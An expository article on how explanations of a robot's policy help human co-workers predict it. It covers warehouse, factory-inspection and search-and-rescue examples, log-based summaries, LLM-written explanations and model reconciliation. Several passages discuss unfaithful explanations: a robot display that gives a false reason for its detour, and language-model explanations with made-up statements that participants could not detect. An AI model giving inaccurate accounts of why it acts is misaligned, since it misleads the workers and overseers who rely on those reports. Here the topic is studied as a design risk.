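# How explanations of a robot's policy help human teammates predict it and correct mistaken expectations

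## Why teammates need to predict a robot, and what a policy explanation is

Human-robot teaming research studies people and robots that depend on each other's actions to finish a shared task. Explainable planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how a machine can give people reasons for its actions. Both fields face the problem that a person working beside a robot keeps guessing what it will do next, and often has to act on the guess before the robot moves. When the guess is wrong, the person steps into the robot's path, waits for help that is not coming, or does a job the robot was about to do. One way to correct such guesses is to explain the robot's policy, the written or learned rule that determines which action it takes in each situation.

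A warehouse robot might carry crates to a packing station. All morning, a co-worker has watched it drive straight through a junction and up a short ramp. In the afternoon it reaches the same junction with a taller stack and turns left into a side aisle. It nearly runs into the co-worker, who had stepped in there to keep out of its way. The robot is working correctly. Its policy is to take every load above 40 kilograms through the side aisle, because a heavy stack might tip on the ramp, and the morning's loads were all lighter. The difference between what the co-worker expected and what the policy made the robot do is an expectation mismatch.

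Engineers often describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which *Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. In the warehouse, a state would record the robot's position, its load and who is standing in which aisle. The actions are to drive on, turn or wait. The probabilities include the chance that a person steps out from behind a shelf. The reward function might give points for each delivery, and take away a few for every second and many for a spilled load. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to every state $s$, and the optimal policy earns the most reward on average over time. A plan is only one sequence of actions from one starting point to a goal, such as driving forward to the junction, turning left, following the side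 aisle, turning right and stopping. Someone who knows this afternoon's plan may still not know what the robot would do with a light load.

The co-worker relies instead on a mental model, a working picture of the task and her teammate that she uses to predict what will happen. How well it serves her at a given moment depends on her situation awareness. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, apply the same levels to a robot teammate. At level 1 the co-worker sees the robot arrive with a tall stack. At level 2 she understands that the weight of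 the stack affects the route. At level 3 she expects the left turn. The levels can fail separately, sometimes with terrible results. Stout and colleagues describe the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401, who became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light in December 1972, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the Florida Everglades.

A policy explanation is information about when or why a robot acts as it does that covers more than one action, such as "Loads above 40 kilograms take the side aisle." A status explanation, such as "Turning left," is a short message about what the robot is doing now or has just chosen to do. Given early enough, that message would have prevented the near miss, but it would not have helped the co-worker predict the robot the next day. Either kind can be faithful or unfaithful. For example, a display on the robot would be unfaithful if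 it gave tipping as the reason for the detour when the software actually avoids the ramp to save battery. The co-worker would still predict the robot correctly for weeks, until it carried a light load on a low battery.

Some mismatches need no policy explanation. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator, because someone drank the cold one that morning. Unlike the warehouse worker, who was wrong about a rule, this user was wrong about what was in the refrigerator, so it is enough to tell them that the cold drink is gone.

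### Why watching is not enough

The robot's morning deliveries fit the rule "always go straight", but they also fit "go straight unless the load exceeds 40 kilograms" and "go straight until noon". These policies agree in every state the co-worker has seen and differ in some she hasn't. Watching longer helps only if she happens to see a state where they differ, and she is least likely to see the rare, dangerous ones.

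Inferring the reasons behind a policy is harder still. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem, with the observation that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with any policy seen in a fixed environment. For example, a reward function that gives every action the same score makes every possible behaviour optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same point about watching a person perform a single task, and proves that two reward functions over states recommend the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by at most a constant added to every state.

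The ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. A robot that avoids a ramp to keep from tipping and one that avoids it to spare its motors will drive identically. If somebody fits the ramp with side rails, the first may start using it while the second still avoids it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this problem for data that depend on the reward only through its average over the possible next states. For any true reward function, there is a second one that such data cannot distinguish from it in the original environment, but that can assign any value to actions whose consequences differ in the new environment.

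These theorems concern what can be deduced from observations alone, but people also rely on assumptions, such as that a teammate with a goal will pursue it efficiently. This assumption works well in routine situations, and a co-worker who meets the same few dozen situations every week may need no explanation. It misleads her when the robot's policy responds to something she cannot see or has not thought of, as it did at the junction, where the efficient route was straight up the ramp.

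### From explanation to coordination

The argument for explaining a robot's policy depends on three steps, any of which can fail. The explanation must correct the person's mental model of the robot, the corrected model must improve the person's predictions, and better predictions must let the person and robot coordinate.

An explanation may not change the co-worker's mental model. She may be too busy to read it, may not believe it, or may not understand it, for example if it refers to motor torque when she thinks in kilograms. It may also tell her what she already knew. For this reason, Sakai and Nagai argue that a robot has to estimate how its user predicts its behaviour before it can choose something useful to say. An unfaithful explanation can also make her mental model worse.

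A co-worker with a corrected model of the robot may still fail to predict what it will do. She cannot apply the 40-kilogram rule if she cannot tell what the stack weighs, and she may need longer to work through a rule with six conditions than the robot takes to reach the junction. Even a correct prediction may not improve her work. The side aisle may be her only way through, so that she can foresee the turn but do nothing about it, or reading the display may take her more time than the prediction saves.

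Evidence for the later links in the chain came first from human teams. Teammates have a shared mental model when their models agree well enough for each to anticipate the others, even when there is no time to talk. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) summarises a 1993 proposal by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse that an effective team shares four models: those of the equipment, the task and its procedures, how members interact, and members' own knowledge, skills and weaknesses. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues tested the idea in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), with 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a combat flight simulator. Pairs with more similar models went on to work together better and perform better. How well they worked together fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance.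 This fits the chain, since similar models should help only by changing what teammates do.

Mathieu and colleagues warned, however, that teammates can agree about their situation and all be wrong. Lim and Klein measured both agreement and accuracy in 71 combat teams of the Singapore Armed Forces. Ten weeks after the teams had formed, each soldier rated how closely 14 statements about the task related to one another, and did the same for 14 statements about teamwork. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six military tasks. Similarity between teammates' models predicted the scores, and so did closeness to the models of three experienced officers. Of three earlier studies of accuracy, one found that teams with more accurate models performed better, and two found no significant relation between accuracy and performance. For a robot's teammate, accuracy seems more important than agreement.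 It is also easier to check than it was for Lim and Klein, who had to rely on expert opinion, because the robot's policy provides a definite right answer.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), pooled 65 studies and found a moderate correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and team performance, after correction for measurement error. Measures of how similar or accurate the members' knowledge was correlated less strongly with performance (0.32) than measures of whether members held different knowledge and knew who knew what (0.44). These correlations cannot show that giving a team a better model would improve its work, but they suggest that a teammate needs the right parts of the other's knowledge, not all of it. Stout and colleagues had similarly guessed that a fighter pilot need not understand how the navigator's radar works, but should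 know when the radar cannot supply crucial flight information. By analogy, a policy explanation should concentrate on the conditions that change what the robot does.

### Practice without explanation

Human teams also build shared models by swapping jobs, and Nikolaidis and Shah tried this with a person and a robot, without either explaining anything to the other. In their task, the person places screws and an industrial robot drills them. In the first phase of each virtual training round, the two keep their normal roles while the software updates its estimate of what the person tends to do. Then they switch roles, and the software raises the reward for each action the person takes in the robot's role, then computes a new policy.

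Thirty-six people took part, and the experimenters deliberately started the robot on a policy unlike the one each person preferred. During training, one group switched roles with the robot, while a comparison group kept their own role and marked each robot action as good, neutral or bad. After training, the drilling actions that people chose for the robot matched its policy 96% of the time in the role-switching group and 75% in the comparison group. Both groups then worked with the real robot. Among the 20 participants who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another, those who had switched roles spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot and 41% less time idle. Some people idled because they were unsure what the robot would do next.

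This is good evidence that the fit between a person's expectations and a robot's policy affects how smoothly they work together. It is weaker evidence about whether people can learn a policy, because the robot was learning too. The match could have risen to 96% because people came to understand the robot or because the robot adopted their habits, and the second probably explains much of the rise. A warehouse robot that must keep heavy loads off a ramp cannot adapt this way to a co-worker who prefers the ramp. Nikolaidis and Shah left task completion time for later work because it depended mostly on each person's preferred strategy.

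### Conforming, signalling and explaining

When the policy cannot simply adapt to the person, a designer can still have the robot resolve a mismatch with the person's expectations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a choice between conforming to people's expectations and changing them through communication. To conform, the robot follows an explicable plan, which is close to what the person already expects, even if another plan would be better for the robot. To change the person's expectations, the robot can explain its plan, for instance through model reconciliation, which corrects the differences between the robot's model and the person's that make the plan look wrong.

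A robot can also convey its goal through its motion. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups is predictable, but observers cannot tell which cup it will take for the first half of the reach. A hand that swings wide to one side makes its target clear early, but its path looks odd.

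Their model supposes that people expect low-cost paths, where cost might be length. Having seen the robot move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$ along the path $\xi_{S \to Q}$, the observer gives each possible goal $G$ a probability

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest way to finish from $Q$, $V_G(S)$ is the cost of the cheapest way from the start, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. If the motion so far would be a detour on the way to some goal, that goal becomes improbable. A legible planner selects the path that makes the true goal most probable, with extra weight on the early part. There is a limit to this. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) the same two researchers found that exaggeration beyond a certain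 point confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the idea with 18 people who filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one in order to fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, legible motion cut the time people needed to identify the right cup by 33% compared with predictable motion. Total task time did not fall significantly. Video showed some participants guessing correctly and starting work, then hesitating to look back at the robot and check, so better prediction improved the team's performance less than it could have.

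The warehouse robot could likewise drift left well before the junction. Like a status message, that would warn the co-worker of this turn, but she still wouldn't know about the 40-kilogram rule. Only an explanation can give her direct information about a situation that has not yet arisen.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

Experiments on explanation measure at least four different things. Some test prediction by showing a person a state and asking which action the robot will take. Some ask the person to judge whether a plan is valid, or whether it is the best available given what the robot knows. Others measure team performance, which covers completion time, score, errors and idle time, or ask people to rate how much they trust the robot, like it or find it intelligent. An explanation may improve one of these without improving another. For example, a person who learns that a ramp is slippery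 may judge the robot's detour sensible but still mispredict what it will do on the next delivery.

Ratings are the easiest of the four to collect, but they can be poor substitutes for the others. In the pooled studies of human teams, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus report that cognition correlated at 0.44 with subjective measures of performance and at 0.31 with objective ones. The tea experiment shows that even a rating of predictability can be misleading. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, though it was designed to depart from the direct path they would expect. Dragan and colleagues then asked 16 other people online to picture the robot's motion before watching both versions, and about 70% of their choices went to the direct path. The people who had worked with the robot had apparently mistaken the motion that was easiest to work with for the one they would have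 expected.

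## A factory inspection robot that answers questions about its own behaviour

A robot that cannot change its policy to suit a co-worker can still answer questions about it. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that composes such answers from a record of the robot's actions. Hayes and Shah wanted co-workers to be able to "synchronize their expectations" with the robot. One of their test cases was a factory robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt.

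Hayes and Shah doubt that reading the robot's control program would help a co-worker much. She would have to pick out the few behaviours that affect her, and a policy learned from data may be just a table of numbers or a neural network. Their system therefore records what the controller does and ignores its inner workings. This let them apply one method to both hand-written conditional logic and policies from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

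### From a log to a sentence

A programmer first annotates the controller's code, marking the functions that count as actions and the variables that describe the state. Whenever a marked function runs, the system logs it along with the current state. The log then becomes a graph, in which each node is a state the robot has been in and each arrow is an action that led from one state to another. The graph resembles a Markov decision process without the reward function, so it records what the robot does but not what its designers were trying to achieve.

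A node might contain the number 0.93 for a part's position across the belt, which means little to a co-worker. So the programmer also writes predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the state with a phrase for each answer. One predicate might test whether the part is within the arm's range, with the phrases "I can reach the part" and "I cannot reach the part". With $n$ predicates, every state reduces to a string of $n$ yes-or-no values, so the system can describe at most $2^n$ situations.

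Suppose someone asks when the robot waits. The system collects the logged states in which it waited and writes each one as a list of conditions. Joining these lists with "or" gives an accurate description, but it would be too long to read. With ten predicates and fifty distinct states, it would contain five hundred conditions. The system shortens it with Quine-McCluskey, an algorithm from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. The algorithm repeatedly merges lists that differ in exactly one condition, then looks for the smallest set of merged lists that still covers every case.

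Let $C_1$ stand for "the belt is moving" and $C_2$ for "a part is on the belt". If the robot waits whenever the belt is empty, moving or not, the merging goes as follows:

$$(C_1 \land \neg C_2) \lor (\neg C_1 \land \neg C_2) = (C_1 \lor \neg C_1) \land \neg C_2 = \neg C_2.$$

The belt is always either moving or not, so $C_1$ drops out. The system puts the phrase for $\neg C_2$ into a sentence template and produces something like "I wait when no part is on the belt."

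This sentence gives a condition under which the robot waits, but that condition may not be the reason it waits. If a warning lamp happened to be off whenever the belt was empty, "I wait when the lamp is off" would fit the log equally well and be just as short. The algorithm cannot determine which condition the controller responds to.

### Anticipation and repair

The system answers three kinds of questions. Two help a co-worker predict what the robot will do, and the third helps her correct her expectations after they prove wrong.

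| Question | How the system finds an answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do X? | It separates the logged states in which the robot did X from the others and describes what sets them apart | Anticipation |
| What will you do when Y? | It finds the logged states that satisfy Y and looks up the robot's actions there | Anticipation |
| Why didn't you do X? | It compares the state in question with logged states in which the robot did X and reports the difference | Repair |

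The "what" question suits a person who knows which situation is coming, for example because she is about to stop the belt. The "when" question suits someone who wants to stay clear of one particular movement and needs to know everything that might trigger it. Only the "why didn't you" question requires her to have seen the robot do something odd. Its answer is limited to the conditions that separate this case from the ones she had in mind.

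Hayes and Shah demonstrated the repair question by injecting a fault into the inspection task. Parts arrived in the top 10% of the belt, beyond the arm's reach, and the robot did not inspect them. To a co-worker watching, this could be a broken camera, a software error or a jammed joint. When she asks why the robot did not inspect the part, it answers that the part is out of reach. It finds this answer by comparing its present state with the logged states in which it inspected a part, where the part was within reach. The co-worker can now fix the problem by moving the parts, and knowing that the robot inspects only parts within reach will help her predict what it does in future.

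The answer depends on someone having written a predicate for reach. If the only predicates had been "a part is on the belt" and "the belt is moving", the faulty state would have had the same description as hundreds of states in which the robot did inspect the part, and the system could not have reported a difference. Co-workers most need explanations of faults that nobody foresaw, but a predicate is most likely to be missing for those faults.

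### Overstatement and understatement

A summary overstates if it attributes an action to the robot in states where the robot does something else, like a false positive on a medical test. For example, "I inspect parts on the belt" overstates because the robot doesn't inspect parts beyond its arm's reach. A summary understates if it leaves out states in which the robot does take the action, like a false negative. "I inspect gearboxes" understates because the robot also inspects other kinds of parts.

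Poorly chosen predicates make some error unavoidable. If two states $s$ and $s'$ have the same string of predicate values, $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$, but the robot inspects the part in only one of them, any formula built from these predicates is still true of both states or false of both. A summary of when the robot inspects must therefore include a state where it doesn't or leave out one where it does, however good the minimisation is.

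Whether overstating or understating does more harm depends on the action. If a robot says it stops for people in more situations than it really does, a co-worker may walk in front of it and get hurt. If it says it swings its arm in fewer situations than it really does, the arm will surprise her. The reverse errors would mostly waste her time, because she would keep away from a harmless robot. A system that minimises the total number of errors, or the length of the sentence, treats all these errors alike.

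Hayes and Shah compared generated summaries with summaries by experts on three tasks: delivering items, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and inspecting parts. Experts leave out conditions that nobody cares about, so their summaries are a good guide to what a useful answer contains, but they are a less reliable standard of accuracy. An expert describing a pole-balancing controller is likely to say that it moves the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling, because that is how people balance a pole. A learned controller might break this rule near the end of the track. The expert's summary would then be too general, and a generated summary with an awkward extra clause about the track would help people predict the controller better. An expert can at least check her summary against the code when the controller uses hand-written conditional logic.

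### Situations missing from the log

The log contains only what has happened, and this limitation matters most when people are near the robot. For example, engineers might test an inspection cell for a week behind a fence. Even if the programmer has written a predicate for a person standing nearby, the log can't show how the robot behaves in that situation, because nobody stood there during the test.

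| Part on the belt | Person nearby | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The robot inspects the part |
| No | No | The robot waits |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing |

Suppose the fence around the robot is removed, and a new co-worker asks what the robot will do when a person is nearby. The system searches its log for states in which a person was nearby, finds none, and so has no actions to list. It may then give the stock reply "I perform no action under those conditions." She will probably take this to mean that the robot stops for people, but nobody knows what it will do.

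*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a variant of the procedure with the same gap. Its method for "what" questions collects the actions taken in recorded states that satisfy the condition, without checking whether there are any such states. Counting them first would be easy and would let the robot reply that it has no record of that situation.

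The answer to a "when" question can err in the opposite direction. Boggess and colleagues give the minimisation algorithm, Quine-McCluskey, one list of states in which the robots take the action and another of states in which they do not. Combinations of conditions on neither list never occurred, and the algorithm can count them either way, whichever makes the formula shorter. For the inspection cell, the shortest formula that fits the two logged rows is "I inspect the part when a part is on the belt," which also covers the third row. From the same log, such a system could therefore imply that the robot inspects parts with a person standing next to it and also reply that it does nothing when a person is there.

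A co-worker who only watches the robot has the same problem. The robot has a perfect memory and has observed its own behaviour for far longer. But its answers only describe the behaviour in its log, even though they sound like descriptions of its policy.

### Tests with people

Hayes and Shah did not run an experiment with human participants, so their results don't show whether the answers improve people's predictions. The best evidence comes from Boggess and colleagues, who adapted the method to teams of robots. In their search-and-rescue task, an aerial robot and a ground robot must work together to rescue a victim, and clearing an obstacle takes two ground robots.

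When they applied the 2017 method directly to ask when the aerial robot rescues the victim, they got a muddled answer. It said that the robot does so when it detects the victim while a certain ground robot is not detecting the fire or is not detecting the obstacle. This formula separates the recorded states correctly, but the fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer omits the fact a teammate would most want to know, that a ground robot has to help.

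Boggess and colleagues therefore filtered the input. For each action, a person specifies in advance which robots and conditions are relevant and which robots must cooperate, and the algorithm uses nothing else. They then asked 116 people to answer six questions with each version. In a typical question, participants saw a map and an explanation and had to say whether a particular robot would rescue the victim in that situation. They got 2.3 questions out of 6 right with the direct adaptation and 5.2 with the filtered version. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction and trust.

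So the content of the explanation made a large difference to prediction, and a logically correct summary was not enough. But the test was undemanding, because participants had the explanation in front of them on a screen, had no task of their own, and did not have to remember a rule or apply it to a moving robot. The improvement also came from further hand-written knowledge, beyond the hand-written predicates.

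The filter was also necessary for speed. In the worst case, the running time of Quine-McCluskey grows in proportion to $3^n/\ln n$ for $n$ yes-or-no conditions, and each additional robot adds its own conditions. The unfiltered method answered a "when" question in 72 milliseconds with three search-and-rescue robots, but had not finished after an hour with four. The filtered method answered in under four seconds for a warehouse with 19 robots.

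In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), the same three researchers dealt with robots that each act on their own limited view, so the order in which the team completes its tasks varies from run to run. Their system works out which tasks always come before others and which have no fixed order. It then generates an explanation that task A "must" be complete before two robots can do task C, but that task B "may" need to be. For comparison, the researchers applied the 2017 method to each robot separately and merged the answers. The 21 people tested made significantly more accurate predictions with the new explanations for all three kinds of question, and took no longer to read them.

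The word "may" signals uncertainty to the person, which the 2017 templates did not do. But it can appear so often that the answer becomes hard to use. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanation were uncertain. The uncertainty also concerns the order of events that the system has observed, so it would not warn the co-worker in the inspection cell that the robot has never encountered a person.

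### Language models in place of templates

Templates produce stiff sentences and can answer only the questions their designer planned for. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write the explanations instead. A language model can phrase conditions naturally and relate them to common-sense goals. It can also make things up, so much of this research is about how to base the text on the policy and check that it is faithful to it.

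In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from recorded states and actions, as Hayes and Shah do. They train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the robot. For any state, the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the chosen action form a short list of conditions. They give a language model that list, a description of the task and a few examples, and it writes the explanation.

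Their experiments show why the list matters. They used simulated search-and-rescue robots with known strategies, so the correct explanation was also known. Some robots removed rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. The researchers picked moments at which both strategies would lead to the same action. When the robot was exploring, GPT-4 with the list of conditions identified the strategy correctly in 90% of 20 cases. When it was given sample states and actions instead, or no evidence about the robot's behaviour, it was never right. It described the robot as trying to clear rubble, because that seemed sensible in a rescue. Such an explanation relies on the assumption that the robot does what seems reasonable, which also misleads human co-workers when a policy is unusual.

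Zhang and colleagues then had 29 people predict a robot's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the new explanations as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a template that put the tree's conditions into words. These figures suggest that the template was worse than no explanation. It did none of the shortening that Hayes and Shah's system does, so the result is stronger evidence against raw lists of conditions than against Boolean summaries. Predictions made with the new explanations were not significantly more or less accurate than those made with a human expert's explanations.

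Participants predicted the robot's behaviour far less accurately with explanations based on sample states and actions, but showed no significant preference between these and the explanations that helped them predict better. Some said in interviews that they had noticed an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it might be true of some other robot. Participants also could not tell which explanations contained false statements, so a factory cannot rely on its workers to notice when a robot's stated reasons are made up.

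The method has two further weak points. First, the list covers only the current action, so it gives little information about later ones. When a robot that cleared rubble promptly was one step from its goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time from the tree-based explanation, compared with 65% from an explanation written without any evidence about behaviour. Second, the tree only imitates the neural network that drives the robot, so text that matches the tree perfectly may still misdescribe the network. Zhang and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a match with the actual decision process, and argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, as when people explain the behaviour of their pets. This defence is fair in routine situations but weaker in rare ones, where a small imitation error could put a person in the wrong place.

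*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise a whole policy. The software converts 50 runs of a simulated agent into text, step by step, and GPT-4 Turbo looks for patterns, such as an agent that follows the right-hand wall until it meets an obstacle. To check the summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own. The generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students accepted 82% of the generated points on the same scoring, but none accepted a claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in adjacent tiles. Missing points are understatements and rejected points are overstatements, so the two percentages quantify the comparison with experts that Hayes and Shah made.

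A student watching a video can check whether a summary matches the agent's visible behaviour, such as avoiding walls, but not whether the stated reason for that behaviour is true. Admoni and colleagues also compared the summaries with short video highlights of the agent in a test with 192 people. About 76% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But when asked to pick out the described agent from three videos, people who read the text did not do significantly better than people who watched the highlights. On one of the three questions, the readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

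*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tools to analyse the policy. One language model reads the user's question and chooses a tool, and another turns the tool's output into prose. The tools can estimate which variables most affected an action, split the expected reward into its parts, or simulate an alternative. The policy being explained controls two pumps that keep the water in a set of tanks at the right level. If a user asks why the controller does not simply switch the pumps on and off, a third language model writes an on-off controller, and the system simulates it and compares the results.

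This is a better way to answer some "why not" questions than searching a log, because the simulation can include situations that have never occurred. It needs an accurate simulator, which exists for water tanks but hardly for how people behave around a robot. Two more language models check that the new code does what the user asked and help repair it when it fails. Kim and colleagues measured these parts carefully. Over 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 picked the right kind of analysis 96.6% of the time without worked examples. But they examined the final prose only by reading samples of it, and no users took part. The system also explains only particular actions, and they leave explaining whole policies for later work.

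### Robots that learn from images and instructions

All of these methods need a description of the state in named variables, and most were used in small grid worlds. The newest factory robots do not provide such a description. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it a vision-language-action model, a single learned network that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movement. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports a 96% success rate and notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

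A co-worker would most want to ask about the other 4%. In a conventional inspection robot, the position of a part is a variable that a predicate can test. In this robot it is implicit in an image, so someone would have to train a separate classifier to decide whether a bracket is within reach. The classifier might be wrong or respond to image features that the robot's policy ignores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decision trees cannot take images as input for this reason. The robot also has no marked functions to log, only a continuous stream of arm and hand movements. Because an instruction can be any sentence, even a very long log will cover a tiny share of the situations the robot might face. An update to the model could also change the policy and make the log out of date.

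In the Mercedes-Benz trial, according to 凤凰网, Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall workflow. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a July 2026 version of that model as able to understand video and organise tasks. If the workflow model passes on its steps as named subtasks, a log of those subtasks would supply the discrete actions that Hayes and Shah's method requires. The robot could then answer questions such as when it moves on to the next bin.

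The robot's answer would be less reliable if someone asked why it skipped a bracket. The workflow model may have decided to skip it, or the movement model may have tried and failed to grasp it. In either case, the workflow model could produce a fluent answer, perhaps that the bracket was out of reach, without any access to what happened in the network that moves the hand. An engineer can test that answer by moving the bracket ten centimetres closer, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the robot now picks it up.

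## A search-and-rescue robot whose map differs from its commander's

The inspection robot built its answers from its own log, regardless of what the co-worker believed. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this kind of explanation a "soliloquy" in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They propose model reconciliation instead, in which the robot corrects the person's model of the task. Their group's usual example is a robot that searches a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. Both start with the same blueprint. The robot then finds corridors closed by rubble and new passages opened by collapsed walls, which the commander's map doesn't show.

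### When a good route looks wrong

Suppose the commander's map shows three open corridors between the robot and a room it has to photograph. Corridor A takes 4 minutes, B takes 7 and C takes 5. The robot has found rubble in A and C. It has also found a fallen wall in the east wing, which opens a passage but doesn't help on this trip. When the robot sets off down B, the commander sees it take the slowest of three routes.

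In this theory, a model $M$ contains the facts at the start, the goal, and the actions with their conditions, effects and costs. The cost of a plan $\pi$ according to a model is $C(\pi, M)$, which is infinite if the plan would not work in that model. Let $M_R$ be the robot's model, $M_H$ the person's idea of it, and $\pi^*$ the cheapest plan in $M_R$. The robot's plan looks wrong if the person can think of a cheaper one:

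$$C(\pi^*, M_H) > \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M_H).$$

In the example, 7 is greater than 4. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of changes to the person's model. It succeeds if the robot's plan costs no more than the best plan in the updated model:

$$C(\pi^*, M_H + \mathcal{E}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M_H + \mathcal{E}).$$

There is also a separate requirement that every change must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot may not make things up.

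If the robot reports only that A is blocked, the commander will think C is the best route, at 5 compared with 7 for B. Once she knows that A and C are both blocked, B is the best route left. The standard is demanding because the robot does not know which alternative she has in mind, so its plan has to match or beat all of them. If she asks why it didn't take A, the robot only has to tell her that A is blocked.

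### Four explanations of the same route

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation, which contain different amounts of information.

| Explanation | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full patch | Every difference between the two models | A is blocked, C is blocked, the wall has fallen |
| Plan patch | Only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan | Nothing, because the commander is right about B |
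| Minimally complete | The fewest changes that make the plan look best | A is blocked, C is blocked |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest changes that make the plan look best and keep it looking best, whatever other differences the person learns of later | A is blocked, C is blocked |

A plan patch ensures the person can see that the plan would work. It is useless here because it gives no information about the alternatives.

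The last two kinds coincide in the example, because the only fact left to learn is the fallen wall, and B remains the best route after she learns it. They differ in another of the group's examples, which involves a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. A Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Suppose a user knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. Telling him that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. But if he later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because it seems to leave that step out. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by replacing the first fact with two others: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it.

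Even a monotonic explanation justifies only the plan it was written for. If the commander next sends the robot to the east wing, the robot will drive through what her map shows as a wall. In a similar rescue example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019), two facts about blocked and open paths justify the robot's route, but the commander still thinks that an unlocked door is locked.

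Telling the commander that Corridor A is blocked will also help her predict every later trip near A. But the minimal methods select facts by how well they justify the current plan, and other facts may better help her predict the next one.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software searches through models rather than routes. It starts from the person's model and makes one change at a time, adding something true or removing something false. After each change, it runs a planner to find the best plan in the new model and checks whether the robot's plan is as good. It tries all single changes before any pairs, and all pairs before any threes, so the first explanation that works is also the shortest.

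For the commander, the search would go as follows:

| Changes made | Cost of B | Best route she can see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | A, at 4 |
| A is blocked | 7 | C, at 5 |
| C is blocked | 7 | A, at 4 |
| The wall has fallen | 7 | A, at 4 |
| A and C are blocked | 7 | B, at 7 |

The search can save time by first trying changes that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the commander expects. She expects the robot to take corridor A, so the state of that corridor is a better first guess than a wall in the east wing.

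To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the software searches in the other direction, starting from the robot's model and putting the person's errors back. It looks for the largest set of errors that can remain, in any combination, without making the plan look wrong. The robot has to explain every error outside that set.

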